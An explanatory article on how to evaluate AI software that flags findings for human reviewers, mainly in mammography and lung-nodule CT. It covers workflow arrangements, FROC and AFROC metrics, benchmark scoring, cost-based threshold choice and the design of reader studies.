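# Evaluating AI systems that flag items for human review

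## How a flagging system and a human reviewer share the work

A flagging system is software that examines a case, marks the items in it that may need attention, and leaves the decision to a person. The case may be an X-ray, a prescription, a contract or a change to a program's code. The marks are called flags, the person is the reviewer, and the target is what the reviewer hopes to catch, such as a cancer, a dosing error or a bug. A correct flag does not always help, because the reviewer may dismiss it or may already have seen the target. Studies of these systems therefore have to look at the reviewer's decisions as well as the software's output.

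Radiology has the longest experience with systems that flag items for human review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first commercial system for mammograms in 1998, and its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) advises manufacturers on how to test such systems with clinicians. It covers "computer-assisted detection", meaning software that directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image that may reveal an abnormality. Radiologists call the reviewer a "reader" and the flags "marks" or "prompts". In other clinical software, flags are usually called "alerts".

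### One mammogram, from image to decision

A screening mammogram usually consists of four X-ray images, one from above and one at an angle for each breast. Many European studies analyze these images with Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. According to *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, the program searches all four views for soft-tissue lesions and for microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can accompany an early cancer. It combines these findings into suspicious regions and scores each region from 1 to 100. A look-up table, whose contents the company does not publish, then converts the highest region score into a score from 1 to 10 for the whole exam.

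That exam score is a ranking. The company calibrated it so that roughly 10% of exams fall at each value, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* of the program. European programmes that invite women every two years find cancer in about 0.5% of exams. Even if every exam with cancer had a score of 10, about 95 of every 100 exams with that score would be free of cancer.

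Suppose the software gives a cluster of specks in the left breast a region score of 72. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that in version 1.7, any region scoring 60 or above gives the whole exam a score of 10. The people running the screening programme choose a further threshold, which determines whether a radiologist sees a mark on the cluster. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 studies, describes the rules used in MASAI, a large Swedish trial. Exams scoring 1 to 7 went to one radiologist without marks, exams scoring 8 or 9 went to one radiologist with marks, and exams scoring 10 went to two radiologists with marks. Two radiologists would therefore have seen the cluster flagged. A fainter cluster in an exam scoring 7 would still have had a region score, but the radiologist would not have seen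 it flagged.

The radiologists then look at the marked spot and the rest of the breast and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. At the Swedish hospital group in *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening*, two radiologists independently label each mammogram "normal" or "suspected malignancy". Two radiologists, sometimes the same ones, look again at the suspicious exams and choose which women need further investigation. Those women have more X-rays, an ultrasound and a needle sample, and laboratory analysis of the tissue settles the diagnosis. The flag comes near the start of this process, and any later step can rule out a wrong one.

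### Four arrangements

Hospitals can put the same software in different places in the workflow, and the place limits what it can improve.

A **second reader** shows its flags only after the reviewer has finished a first look. A radiologist, for example, reads the whole case without help, then switches on the flags and checks whether they point to anything new. Fujioka, Tsukada and colleagues (2024) write in *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* that many approved products work this way. The arrangement is well suited to catching targets the reviewer overlooked. It is unlikely to save time, since the reviewer must check the flags after doing a full read, and it reduces false alarms only if the reviewer may withdraw a finding that the system did not flag.

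In some programmes, different people take the second look. In the British study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, known as GEMINI, radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's output. When they decided against recall but the software flagged the exam, a panel of two or three senior readers reviewed it with the suspicious regions displayed. The panel reviewed only exams that the first readers had cleared, so this step could add recalls but not remove them.

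With a **concurrent reader**, the flags are visible from the start. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* describes a Spanish programme in which radiologists read each exam while viewing the system's findings and made the recall decision themselves. This approach can save time as well as catch misses. According to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, several studies of chest scans found concurrent reading faster than second reading, with minimally poorer performance. However, the reviewer doesn't form an independent opinion first, which leaves more room for automation bias, the tendency to follow the system's decision to flag or not flag an item against one's own evidence.

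Both arrangements have measured gains, but the gains are uneven. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled studies of lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that may be early cancers. Readers with flags found 39% more nodules than readers without them (95% confidence interval 8% to 79%). False positives per scan rose in four of the five studies that counted them. Second reading added an average of 78 seconds per scan, but the interval ran from 58 seconds saved to 213 seconds added, and the estimate for concurrent reading was too imprecise to be useful. Singh and colleagues warn that their intervals are probably too narrow, because the same people read the same scans with and without flags and the original studies did not publish the paired data.

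**Triage** changes when a person looks, or how many people look. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) defines a strict version: the software notifies chosen clinicians that an urgent image is waiting, marks no location in it, and removes no case from the queue. The FDA gives time to review as an example of a suitable measure, and it is the natural choice. A patient with a dangerous finding may get attention sooner, but the radiologist has no mark to help find it. Moving one case up also delays other patients' cases, which the FDA lists among the risks. MASAI used a looser form of triage, in which the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read.

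A **filter** shows the reviewer only what the system flagged. In lung screening, this means the radiologist checks the marked nodules and does not search the rest of the scan. In breast screening, it usually means nobody reads the exams with the lowest scores. Radiologists also call AI used this way a "first reader". *Low‐dose computed tomography lung cancer screening* points out that this arrangement reduces the workload most and demands the highest accuracy, because nobody can correct the system's misses. The European guide to thoracic imaging described it as not yet licensed for clinical work.

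The breast-screening literature often calls filters "triage" too, which makes its results easy to misread. Sossavi and colleagues pooled studies of both kinds under that name and found cancer detection about equal to that of two radiologists, 11% fewer recalls, and 44% to 70% fewer initial readings. But most of the evidence comes from simulations. Researchers apply a rule to old exams and work out what would have happened, so the results don't reflect how radiologists might read differently if they knew the easy cases were gone.

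### What counts as right

To score a flag, evaluators must first establish whether a target was there, and the evidence they use for this is called the reference standard. The FDA's examples include a biopsy, a laboratory test, a later examination and the judgement of clinicians other than the readers under test. The evidence is usually weakest for cases that everyone passed as normal. In breast cancer screening, a woman who is not recalled has no biopsy, so a study can call her cancer-free only after following her for some time. Without that follow-up, a cancer that both the system and the radiologist missed is recorded as a correct "normal".

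Given a reference standard, four measures do most of the work:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of real targets that the system, the reviewer or the two together find.
- **Specificity** is the share of target-free cases that they correctly leave alone.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flags that point to a real target.
- **Prevalence** is the share of cases that contain a target.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases contain one target each, a prevalence of 1%. The system finds 9 of the 10 targets, a sensitivity of 90%, and makes an average of 0.5 false flags per case, so the reviewer receives 9 true flags and 500 false ones. The positive predictive value is 9 divided by 509, or 1.8%, and the reviewer has to dismiss about 56 false flags for every true one. A reviewer who correctly dismisses 98% of the false flags still acts on 10 of them, which is more than the 9 true flags.

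The positive predictive value is low mostly because targets are rare. In a test set of 1,000 cases, 100 of which contain a target, the same system would produce 90 true flags and the same 500 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 15%. Researchers often enrich test sets this way because a natural sample with enough cancers would have to be very large. The FDA accepts the practice but warns that it biases predictive values, and that readers who realise how common the disease is in the test set may read cases differently.

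Specificity also depends on how the 0.5 false flags per case are distributed. If the 500 false flags fall on 500 different target-free cases, the system leaves 490 of the 990 target-free cases unflagged, a specificity of 49%. If they fall on 100 difficult cases, with five flags on each, specificity is 90%. A higher threshold would remove some of the false flags but might reduce sensitivity by a tenth or two. The FROC curve plots that trade-off.

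How many of the 10 targets the reviewer ends up finding depends on the arrangement, and on whether the person and the system miss the same things. Suppose the reviewer alone would find 8. If the target that the system missed is also one of the reviewer's two misses, a second reader can rescue only one, and the pair can reach 9. If the system missed a target that the reviewer finds anyway, the flags cover both of the reviewer's misses and the pair can reach 10. In general, the sensitivity of the pair is

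h + (1 − h) × r × a

where h is the reviewer's own sensitivity, r is the share of the reviewer's misses that the system flags, and a is the share of those flags that the reviewer accepts. (The formula assumes that the reviewer withdraws none of the original findings.) With h at 0.8, r at 1 and a at 0.5, the pair finds 9 targets in 10. The system's headline sensitivity of 90% does not reveal r, which in this example could be 0.5 or 1.

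For a filter, the sensitivity of the pair is the system's sensitivity multiplied by the share of true flags that the reviewer accepts. The system's sensitivity here is 90%, so the pair's cannot exceed 90% even if the reviewer accepts every true flag. If the reviewer accepts 90% of true flags, the pair's sensitivity is 81%, barely above the 80% the reviewer would have achieved alone.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

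Reports on flagging systems often say that the AI "improves detection" without specifying the measure. It could be the accuracy of the system alone, the unaided reviewer, or the reviewer using the system, or it could be the effect on patient outcomes.

Two breast-ultrasound programs approved in Japan, both covered in the review by Fujioka and colleagues, were tested in different ways. Researchers compared METIS Eye on its own with 20 surgeons on a subset of test images. The software reached a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%, while the surgeons' medians were 67% and 81%. These results do not show what a surgeon would do with the program's advice. For RN-Descartes, 18 readers judged 52 sets of images with and without flags. With flags, their sensitivity per case rose from 84% to 95% and their specificity from 66% to 87%. This test is much more relevant to the use of flags, though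 52 sets is a small sample.

A Swedish screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, measured the system alone, the radiologists alone and the combinations on the same 55,581 exams. A high score from the software counted as an abnormal reading, and when readings disagreed a meeting of radiologists settled the matter. Sossavi and colleagues give the results:

| Who read the exam | Cancers found per 1,000 exams | Women recalled |
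|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93% |
| Software alone | 4.43 | 1.55% |
| One radiologist and the software | 4.70 | 2.80% |
| Two radiologists and the software | 4.84 | 3.1% |

The software alone found slightly fewer cancers than the two radiologists, but using all three together raised the total because the software caught some cancers the radiologists had missed. Nobody could have calculated the combined figure, 4.84, from the two figures at the top of the table.

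The effect on outcomes is less direct and includes earlier treatment and fewer deaths, but also needless biopsies and hours of staff time. A reader study on stored images cannot measure these effects, since its readers know that no patient's care depends on their answers. Early mammography software looked good in tests but failed to help in practice. Conversely, triage may get a patient treated sooner without changing the radiologist's accuracy, so a study that measured only accuracy would find no benefit.

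## Measuring the flagging system alone

Evaluators usually start by measuring the accuracy of the software alone, because this test needs no reviewers. They run the system on a set of cases, compare its flags with the reference standard, and count the matches and mismatches. Counting becomes difficult when one case can contain several targets and receive several flags.

### Why one score per case is not enough

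Evaluators usually judge a diagnostic test by its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each case has one score. Evaluators pick a threshold, treat every case above it as positive, and plot sensitivity against the share of target-free cases wrongly treated as positive. Repeating this at other thresholds produces the curve. The area under it is the probability that a random case with a target scores higher than a random case without one.

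When a system flags several spots in one case, evaluators commonly give the case the score of its highest-scoring flag. *A Comprehensive Review of Performance Metrics for Computer-Aided Detection Systems* (Park, 2024) describes how this can fail. A lung scan contains four nodules. The software places four flags, with scores of 0.35, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90, but only the flags at 0.40 and 0.60 fall on nodules. The scan scores 0.90, which an ROC analysis counts as a confident success. At a threshold of 0.70, the radiologist would see only one flag, in the wrong place, and the analysis would still record a true positive.

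ROC analysis also wastes information. Dev Chakraborty, who helped bring the alternative method into radiology, explains in the textbook chapter *The FROC paradigm and visual search* that ROC analysis gives an expert who finds the lesion the same credit as a novice who marks healthy tissue in the same image. This makes the difference between them harder to detect, so a study needs more readers and more cases. The same applies when comparing two programs.

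One score per case is enough when location doesn't matter, as in Chakraborty's example of diffuse interstitial lung disease, which has no single spot to mark. A single score also suits a filter that only decides whether anyone opens the case, because the per-case specificity is then the share of normal cases that radiologists can skip.

### Building the FROC curve

The alternative comes from research on hearing. In 1961 Egan, Greenberg and Schulman had listeners press a button whenever they heard a brief tone in background noise. They called the task "free-response" because the listeners did not know how many tones to expect and could respond any number of times. Similarly, a radiologist or program searching a scan does not know how many abnormalities to expect and can mark any number of places.

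To build a free-response ROC (FROC) curve, evaluators first need a rule that decides whether a flag hits a target. LUNA16, a public benchmark for programs that find lung nodules, uses a simple one: a flag is a hit if it lies no further from the nodule's centre than the nodule's radius. Evaluators then calculate two fractions at each threshold t:

sensitivity(t) = targets hit by a flag scoring t or more ÷ all targets

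false positives per case(t) = false flags scoring t or more ÷ all cases

Chakraborty calls sensitivity the "lesion localization fraction" and false positives per case the "non-lesion localization fraction", and discourages ROC terms such as "false positive" for individual flags. The lung-nodule literature mostly uses the ROC terms anyway. Sensitivity is the fraction of lesions flagged, so it cannot exceed 1. False positives are averaged over cases and have no upper limit, because one case can have any number of them.

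Suppose a program examines five scans. Scan A has two nodules, B and C have one each, and D and E have none. Every nodule is 10 mm across, so a hit must lie within 5 mm of the centre. The program places seven flags:

| Score | Scan | Distance from nearest nodule's centre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | A | 2 mm | Hit |
| 0.80 | B | 3 mm | Hit |
| 0.70 | D | No nodule in scan | False |
| 0.60 | A | 7 mm, from the second nodule | False |
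| 0.50 | B | 40 mm | False |
| 0.45 | D | No nodule in scan | False |
| 0.40 | C | 4 mm | Hit |

With the threshold above 0.95 there are no flags, so the curve starts at zero on both axes. As the threshold falls, each new hit moves the curve up by one quarter, because there are four nodules, and each new false flag moves it right by one fifth, because there are five scans. At a threshold of 0.75 the program has two hits and no false flags, a sensitivity of 50% at 0 false positives per scan. At 0.55 it still has two hits but also two false flags, or 50% at 0.4. At 0.35 it has three hits and four false flags, or 75% at 0.8. Joining the points from all the thresholds gives the FROC curve.

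Denominator errors are easy to make and hard to notice. *Deep Learning for Early Breast Cancer Detection on Contrast-Enhanced Breast MRI* (Jung, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 3.9 false positives per exam for cancers up to 1 cm, 13.4 for larger ones, and 17.4 for the whole test set. An overall average cannot be higher than the averages of both groups. The figures are consistent if the researchers divided each group's false flags by all 330 exams. In that case, the rate for the 76 exams with small cancers was about 17 per exam, not 3.9.

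### How close is close enough

The flag at 0.60 in the invented data missed the second nodule in scan A by 2 mm. Under a looser rule it would have been a hit. For round nodules, Chakraborty suggests imagining two coins of the nodule's size, one centred on the nodule and one on the flag, and accepting the flag if the coins touch. For a nodule 10 mm across, this allows a distance of 10 mm instead of 5 mm. The program's output stays the same, but its results improve:

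| Threshold | Sensitivity, 5 mm rule | False positives per scan, 5 mm rule | Sensitivity, 10 mm rule | False positives per scan, 10 mm rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.55 | 50% | 0.4 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 0.35 | 75% | 0.8 | 100% | 0.6 |

When a looser distance rule turns a false positive into a hit, the hit count rises and the false positive count falls. The looser rule also makes chance hits more likely, since doubling the permitted distance in a three-dimensional scan makes the accepted volume eight times larger.

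Other studies use different rules for what counts as a hit. Jung and colleagues had the program draw boxes, and counted a hit when the overlap between its box and the radiologists' box was at least half of the total area the two covered. A box of the right size but shifted sideways by a third of its width would only just pass. *MP2RAGE vs. MPRAGE surface-based morphometry in focal epilepsy* required the centre of a flagged region to lie inside the outlined lesion, and describes this rule as stricter than the one in many other studies. Sensitivities from studies with different rules are therefore not directly comparable.

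Chakraborty argues against any rigid rule for how close a mark must be, because that depends on what the next clinician will do with it. He recommends that an independent radiologist settle doubtful cases. That makes sense for a study of one system in one clinic, but a public benchmark needs a fixed rule, because otherwise two teams could receive different scores for the same flags. Flags written in words have no coordinates, so they need a different kind of rule.

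Evaluators must also decide what to do with flags that are neither clear hits nor clear errors. LUNA16 counts several flags on one nodule as a single hit and keeps the highest score. Its treatment of disputed findings matters more. In *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules*, Setio, Traverso and colleagues (2016) report that four radiologists marked the benchmark's 888 scans. Between them, they marked 2,290 nodules of 3 mm or more, but all four agreed on only 777. The benchmark's targets are the 1,186 nodules that at least three radiologists marked. Flags on the other 1,104 nodules, on smaller nodules or on other abnormalities count neither for nor against a program.

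Even this reference standard was incomplete. Setio and colleagues combined several programs and examined the 222 false positives that remained when the combined system was set to average 0.25 false positives per scan. Researchers first removed the obvious errors and the flags close to lesions already on record, and four experts judged the rest. At least three of the four accepted 69 flags as nodules of 3 mm or more. By the benchmark's own standard, 31% of the 222 false positives were therefore real nodules that the original radiologists had missed or had not agreed on. The check could find overlooked nodules that the programs had flagged, but not those that the programs had also missed, so it could only improve the programs' apparent accuracy.

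### Summary scores

A curve is awkward to rank, so LUNA16 reduces it to the average sensitivity at seven rates of false positives per scan:

score = [S(1/8) + S(1/4) + S(1/2) + S(1) + S(2) + S(4) + S(8)] ÷ 7

where S(f) is the sensitivity when the threshold allows an average of f false positives per scan. CUMedVis, the best single entry in one of the two tracks in 2016, had sensitivities of 67.7%, 83.4%, 92.7%, 97.2%, 98.1%, 98.3% and 98.3%, so its score was 0.908. Programs in that track did not search the scans. They sorted a supplied list of about 755,000 candidate spots, which included only 1,166 of the 1,186 nodules. No entry could exceed 98.3%, however many false positives it was allowed.

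The average depends heavily on the choice of false-positive rates. CUMedVis would average 85% over the four lowest rates and 98% over the four highest. According to the benchmark's website, most clinical systems operate at 1 to 4 false positives per scan. The organisers included lower rates to make the task harder and to test whether a program could work more or less on its own. A hospital that wants flags for a radiologist to check should look at the sensitivity near the rate it plans to use. Rankings can also change with the rate. Another entry, JackFPR, found 73.4% of nodules at 1/8 of a false positive per scan, compared with 67.7% for CUMedVis, but CUMedVis was ahead from 1/4 upward.

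Averaging false positives over all scans also hides whether they cluster on a few scans. In an extreme example from Park, one scan has 100 false flags and the other 99 have none, which averages 1 per scan.

The alternative FROC (AFROC) curve deals with this by changing the horizontal axis. It keeps sensitivity per target but plots it against

share of clean cases flagged(t) = target-free cases with at least one flag scoring t or more ÷ all target-free cases

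In the invented data, D and E are the clean scans. At a threshold of 0.55, D has one false flag and E has none, so the share of clean scans with at least one false flag is 50%. At 0.35, D has a second false flag, but the share is still 50%. The false flags in A and B do not count on this axis because those scans contain nodules.

If false flags fall independently and at the same average rate on every clean case, their number per case follows a Poisson distribution, and the two horizontal axes are linked by

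share of clean cases flagged = 1 − e^(−λ)

where λ is the average number of false flags per clean case. An average of 0.5 then touches 39% of clean cases, and an average of 2 touches 86%. Real false flags often cluster on difficult cases, which lowers the share. Park's example has an average of 1, for which the formula predicts 63%, but only 1% of its scans have a false flag. The reverse problem arises with systems that flag a great deal. At averages of 5 and 8 the formula gives more than 99% in both cases, so the AFROC curve barely separates them even though one system creates much more work than the other.

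Both axes of the AFROC curve run from 0 to 1, so the area under it can serve as a summary score:

area = [number of pairs the target wins + ½ × number of ties] ÷ number of pairs

Each pair consists of one target and one clean case. A pair counts as 1 if the flag on the target scores higher than every flag on the clean case, and as 0.5 if neither has a flag. The invented data contain four targets and two clean scans, which make eight pairs. Five pairs count as 1 and one counts as 0.5, so the area is 5.5 ÷ 8, or 0.69. Under the 10 mm rule, it would be 0.75.

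An area of 0.5 indicates guessing on an ordinary ROC curve, but here a system that never flags anything scores exactly 0.5, because every pair is tied. A system that flags at random scores lower, since it marks clean cases and rarely hits a target. Another chapter of Chakraborty's book, *Meanings of FROC figures of merit*, therefore describes 0.5 as reasonable performance.

Both curves still give more weight to patients with many targets. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* uses the weighted AFROC curve, which divides a total weight of 1 among the targets in each case. In the invented data, each nodule in scan A would count for half, and sensitivity at the lowest threshold would be (½ + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or 83%, instead of 75%.

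### Two commercial systems and two radiologists

*Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* (Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese study, shows how much these choices matter with commercial products. It tested two programs and two radiologists on CT scans from 102 patients with confirmed or suspected lung cancer. The programs were Fujifilm's nodule detector (AI 1) and Plusman's Plus.Lung.Nodule (AI 2), both run at their standard settings. The radiologists worked without clinical information and had to mark every nodule above a minimum size, whether or not it would need follow-up.

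| | Sensitivity | False positives per scan | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 90.4% | 1.61 | 66.0% |
| Radiologist B | 94.3% | 3.56 | 47.8% |
| AI 1 | 89.2% | 5.28 | 36.9% |
| AI 2 | 80.2% | 7.97 | 25.8% |

Radiologist A found only about four more of the 353 nodules than AI 1, but made less than a third as many false marks. The study reports one operating point for each program instead of a curve, but this is enough to show that AI 1 could not have matched radiologist A by using a higher threshold. Raising the threshold removes flags and cannot add hits, so at radiologist A's rate of 1.61 false positives per scan, AI 1 could have found at most 89.2% of the nodules, and probably fewer.

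To set the reference standard, a chest radiologist with 10 years' experience first reviewed the scans. A second, with 19 years' experience, then checked the findings with access to clinical and pathology reports and to the marks of the two radiologists and two programs being tested. The two experts settled disagreements by discussion. Because the second expert saw all the marks, a real nodule was less likely to count as a false positive, which was the problem in LUNA16. But a nodule that the first expert, both tested radiologists and both programs overlooked would probably be missing from the standard, so all four sensitivities may be somewhat too high.

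The size limits favoured AI 1 because the researchers adopted its thresholds, 3 mm for solid nodules and 5 mm for hazy "ground-glass" ones. AI 2 flags nodules as small as 2 mm, so a real 2.5 mm nodule that it found counted as a false positive. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflated its false-positive rate. The size limits do not explain AI 2's lower sensitivity, since all the nodules in the standard were large enough for it to flag.

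Six of the 102 patients also had a large influence on the results, because they had at least ten nodules each and together accounted for 138 of the 353 nodules (39%). AI 2 was less likely to find nodules in these patients after adjustment for other features, so weighting each patient equally might have narrowed its gap with the others. The test used to compare sensitivities treats each nodule as independent, but nodules in the same patient tend to be alike, so the uncertainty is probably larger than reported. LUNA16 avoids this problem by resampling whole scans to calculate confidence intervals.

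The results may not apply to screening. The scans used slices 5 mm thick, whereas developers typically train such programs on slices of 1 to 1.25 mm, and many patients had other lung problems. Since all the patients had confirmed or suspected cancer, the study cannot show how often the programs would flag a healthy person's scan.

### Choosing an operating point by cost

Where a system should operate on its FROC curve depends on the reward for correct marks and the penalty for wrong ones, which the curve doesn't show. Chakraborty imagines an observer guessing the position of a sun hidden by clouds. If the observer earns a dollar for each correct mark and pays a dollar for each wrong one, the sensible choice is to make no marks. If wrong marks are free, the sensible choice for the same observer, with the same eyesight, is to cover the sky with them.

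For a flagging system, the expected cost per case at a given threshold is roughly

cost = m × T × (1 − S) + c × f

where m is the cost of a missed target, T the average number of targets per case, S the sensitivity, c the cost of checking a false flag, and f the number of false positives per case. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the extra targets found save more than the extra false flags cost. On a smooth FROC curve, the best point is where the slope has fallen to c ÷ (m × T).

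The CUMedVis results can serve as an example. LUNA16 has 1,186 nodules in 888 scans, so T is 1.34. If checking one false flag costs 1 unit, the costs per scan are:

| False positives per scan | Sensitivity | Cost if a miss costs 5 | Cost if a miss costs 20 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 83.4% | 1.4 | 4.7 | 22.4 |
| 1/2 | 92.7% | **1.0** | 2.4 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 97.2% | 1.2 | **1.7** | 4.7 |
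| 2 | 98.1% | 2.1 | 2.5 | **4.5** |
| 4 | 98.3% | 4.1 | 4.5 | 6.3 |

The worse a miss is compared with a check, the more false flags are worth accepting. But even if a miss is 100 times as bad as a check, going from 2 to 4 false positives per scan isn't worthwhile, because it adds only 0.2 percentage points of sensitivity. When targets are rare, fewer false flags are worth accepting. With one target per 100 cases, the same sensitivities, and a miss still 100 times as bad as a check, the best of the seven rates would be 1/4 false positives per scan.

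Choosing m is the difficult part. A missed cancer may be fatal, while a missed 4 mm nodule may do no harm, and a single value of m gives both the same weight. An evaluator can give different kinds of target different weights, or calculate the best threshold for a range of values of m and see whether it changes much.

### Why the pair may need a different setting

The calculation above leaves out the targets that a radiologist finds without help and the correct flags that the radiologist dismisses. Suppose the radiologist alone finds 90% of targets, and the system flags the remaining 10% as reliably as it flags the others. Its correct flags then help only with that 10%, but its false flags still take as long to check. With a miss weighted at 100, the best of the seven rates falls from 2 false positives per scan to 1. If the radiologist also accepts only half of the correct flags on overlooked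 targets, the best rate falls to 1/2.

The best threshold can also be lower for the pair than for the system alone, because the targets people overlook may be faint ones that the software gives low scores. If a radiologist finds 90 of 100 targets, a system with a high threshold might flag 85, including only 3 of the 10 that the radiologist missed. Suppose a lower threshold flags 5 more targets, 4 of which the radiologist missed. The system's own detection rate rises only slightly, from 85% to 90%, but if the radiologist accepts every correct flag, the number of missed targets that the system helps recover rises from 3 to 7. That gain may justify many more false flags.

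The system that performs better alone may not help a human reviewer more. In Watanabe and colleagues' study, radiologist A was much less likely to find ground-glass nodules than solid ones. AI 1 showed a similar but statistically uncertain weakness, while AI 2 showed none. The researchers suggest that AI 2 might help more with these nodules, even though its overall sensitivity was lower. They did not test either program together with a radiologist, and the sample contained only 34 ground-glass nodules.

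Jung and colleagues tested a detection program alone and with radiologists, on 76 breast cancers of 1 cm or less. The program alone had a sensitivity of 75.3%, and 20.8% of its marks were correct. Three radiologists working without it had an average sensitivity of 89.5%, and 72.9% of their marks were correct. When they read the scans again with the program's marks, the share of their own marks that were correct rose to 83.2%, while their sensitivity fell to 86.8%. The researchers report neither change as statistically significant, and the radiologists knew that every exam contained exactly one cancer, which makes the task unlike screening. Still, the radiologists made fewer false marks after seeing the program's marks, even though most of those were false. They did not find more of the small cancers that the program was intended to help them find.

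## Reader studies with and without flags

In the small reader study by Jung and colleagues, three radiologists read the same scans twice, once without the program's marks and once with them. In such studies, several people judge a fixed set of cases under both conditions, and evaluators score their answers against the reference standard. Statisticians call this design "multi-reader multi-case" (MRMC). Researchers can run such a study on stored images in a few months.

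In a much larger study, *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (2025), Twilt, Saha and colleagues recruited 61 readers from 53 centres in 17 countries. The readers looked for the more aggressive grades of prostate cancer on scans from 360 men. When they had the software's help, they saw a map of suspicious areas laid over the scan and a score from 1 to 10 for the whole exam.

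### Choosing the cases and the readers

Reader studies usually use enriched test sets. *Improving Accuracy and Efficiency with Concurrent Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Conant, Toledano and colleagues, 2019) used 260 exams from tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a stack of thin slices through the breast. Of the women examined, 65 had cancer and another 65 had a biopsy-confirmed benign lesion.

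The choice of which cases to exclude can change a study's result. Conant and colleagues excluded two cancers that did not show on the mammogram and two invasive cancers larger than 2.5 cm. Both exclusions increase the benefit that flags can show, because flags cannot help radiologists find a cancer that is not visible on the mammogram, and few radiologists need help finding a very large one. The effect here is probably slight because only four cancers were excluded.

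The FDA also lets manufacturers add difficult cases, which it calls a stress test. It warns that this can exaggerate the benefit of software that helps most with such cases. It advises against choosing cases based on how the software performed on them. If a manufacturer used only cancers its software had flagged, the study would test how readers respond to software that never misses a cancer.

The choice of readers affects the result just as much. In the prostate study, flags raised the area under the ROC curve (AUC) by about 0.033 on average across all 61 readers, but by 0.018 for those who described themselves as experts and 0.053 for the others. A study with only experts would therefore have reported roughly half the average gain. A hospital needs the figure for readers like its own.

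### Decisions, ratings and locations

The FDA suggests that readers first make the decision they would make in the clinic, such as whether to recall a patient, and then rate their suspicion on a finer scale. The decisions give the readers' sensitivity and specificity, and the ratings give their ROC curve. In the prostate study, readers marked lesions using categories 3 to 5 of PI-RADS, the standard five-point scale for prostate MRI, and gave each man a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

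Results from older mammography software show why decisions alone can mislead. The 19 radiologists in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* read 120 mammograms that earlier readers had passed as normal. Cancer was found in 31 of the women before their next screening. The program marked an average of 2.8 spots per exam and put at least one mark on 82% of the cancer-free exams. With its marks, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32% to 42%, but they also recalled more of the cancer-free exams, 24% instead of 17%.

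A simple calculation suggests that sensitivity rose almost entirely because the radiologists became readier to recall women, and that they hardly improved at telling which women had cancer. The standard model assumes that a reader's suspicion follows a bell curve for cancer-free exams and an identical curve, shifted upward, for exams with cancer, and that the reader recalls every woman above some threshold. The size of the shift measures how well the reader distinguishes the two groups, and the figures imply a shift of 0.49 standard deviations without marks and 0.51 with them. The estimate is rough because it pools 19 people's answers, but it shows that a rise in sensitivity alone is little evidence that readers have become better at recognizing cancer.

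An ROC curve distinguishes a reader who tells diseased from healthy cases better with flags from one who only recalls patients more readily, because the second reader moves along the same curve. The FDA recommends an ROC measure in the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity alongside it to show performance at the threshold clinicians use.

Studies also differ in whether they score location. Conant and colleagues gave credit for a cancer only when the reader marked it in the right place. The main analysis by Twilt and colleagues used one score per man, so a reader who marked the wrong part of the prostate could still earn credit.

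### Two sessions or one

In a **crossover** study, each reader judges each case twice in separate sessions, once with flags and once without. In the first session of the prostate study, each reader read 60 scans, half with flags and half without, in four alternating blocks. Four weeks later, they read all 60 again with the conditions swapped and the scans in a new order.

The gap between sessions, known as the washout, gives readers time to forget the cases. If the flagged session comes first, a radiologist who remembers that the software flagged a scan may find the cancer without the flag in the second session, which makes the flags look less useful than they were. If the unaided session comes first, memory helps the reader in the flagged session and makes the flags look more useful than they were. The FDA recommends a washout of at least four weeks and says a longer one may be advisable.

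Readers also get faster and more confident as they practise on the study's workstation. If everyone read unaided first, that improvement would look like a benefit of the flags. Swapping the order for half of the readings spreads practice evenly over the two conditions, but readers can still carry what they learn from the flags into later unaided readings. A radiologist who learns from the software that she tends to skip one corner of the image may start checking it without the flags, and the study would then underestimate their benefit.

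In a **sequential** study, the reader records an answer for a case unaided, then sees the flags and may revise it. Both steps happen in one session, so no washout period is needed. Because the second answer is a revision of the first, the reader's day-to-day inconsistency does not add noise to the comparison, and the study can often use fewer readers or cases.

The drawback of a sequential study is that readers always give the aided answer second, after more time looking at the image. Suppose a reader finds 80 of 100 targets at first, and a second look would turn up 3 more without flags and 8 more with them. The measured benefit of the flags is 8 targets, although they account for only 5. Researchers could measure the effect of the second look by giving readers one without flags on some cases. Readers who know that flags are coming may also hurry their first look, which lowers the unaided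 score and makes the flags seem more valuable.

The FDA pairs the sequential design with second readers and the crossover design with concurrent readers. In a sequential study, the human reader has already searched the whole image before any flag appears, so the results cannot show whether flags visible from the start would draw attention away from the rest of the image. A crossover study of a concurrent reader can show that, but it provides little evidence of how well the same program would work as a check after a full reading.

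### Why readers and cases both count as samples

A hospital that buys the software will use it with radiologists and patients who were not in the study. The study's readers and cases matter only as samples of those larger groups, and an unlucky sample of either can produce a misleading result. The cancers in the test set may happen to be ones the software is good at finding, or the readers may happen to respond well to flags.

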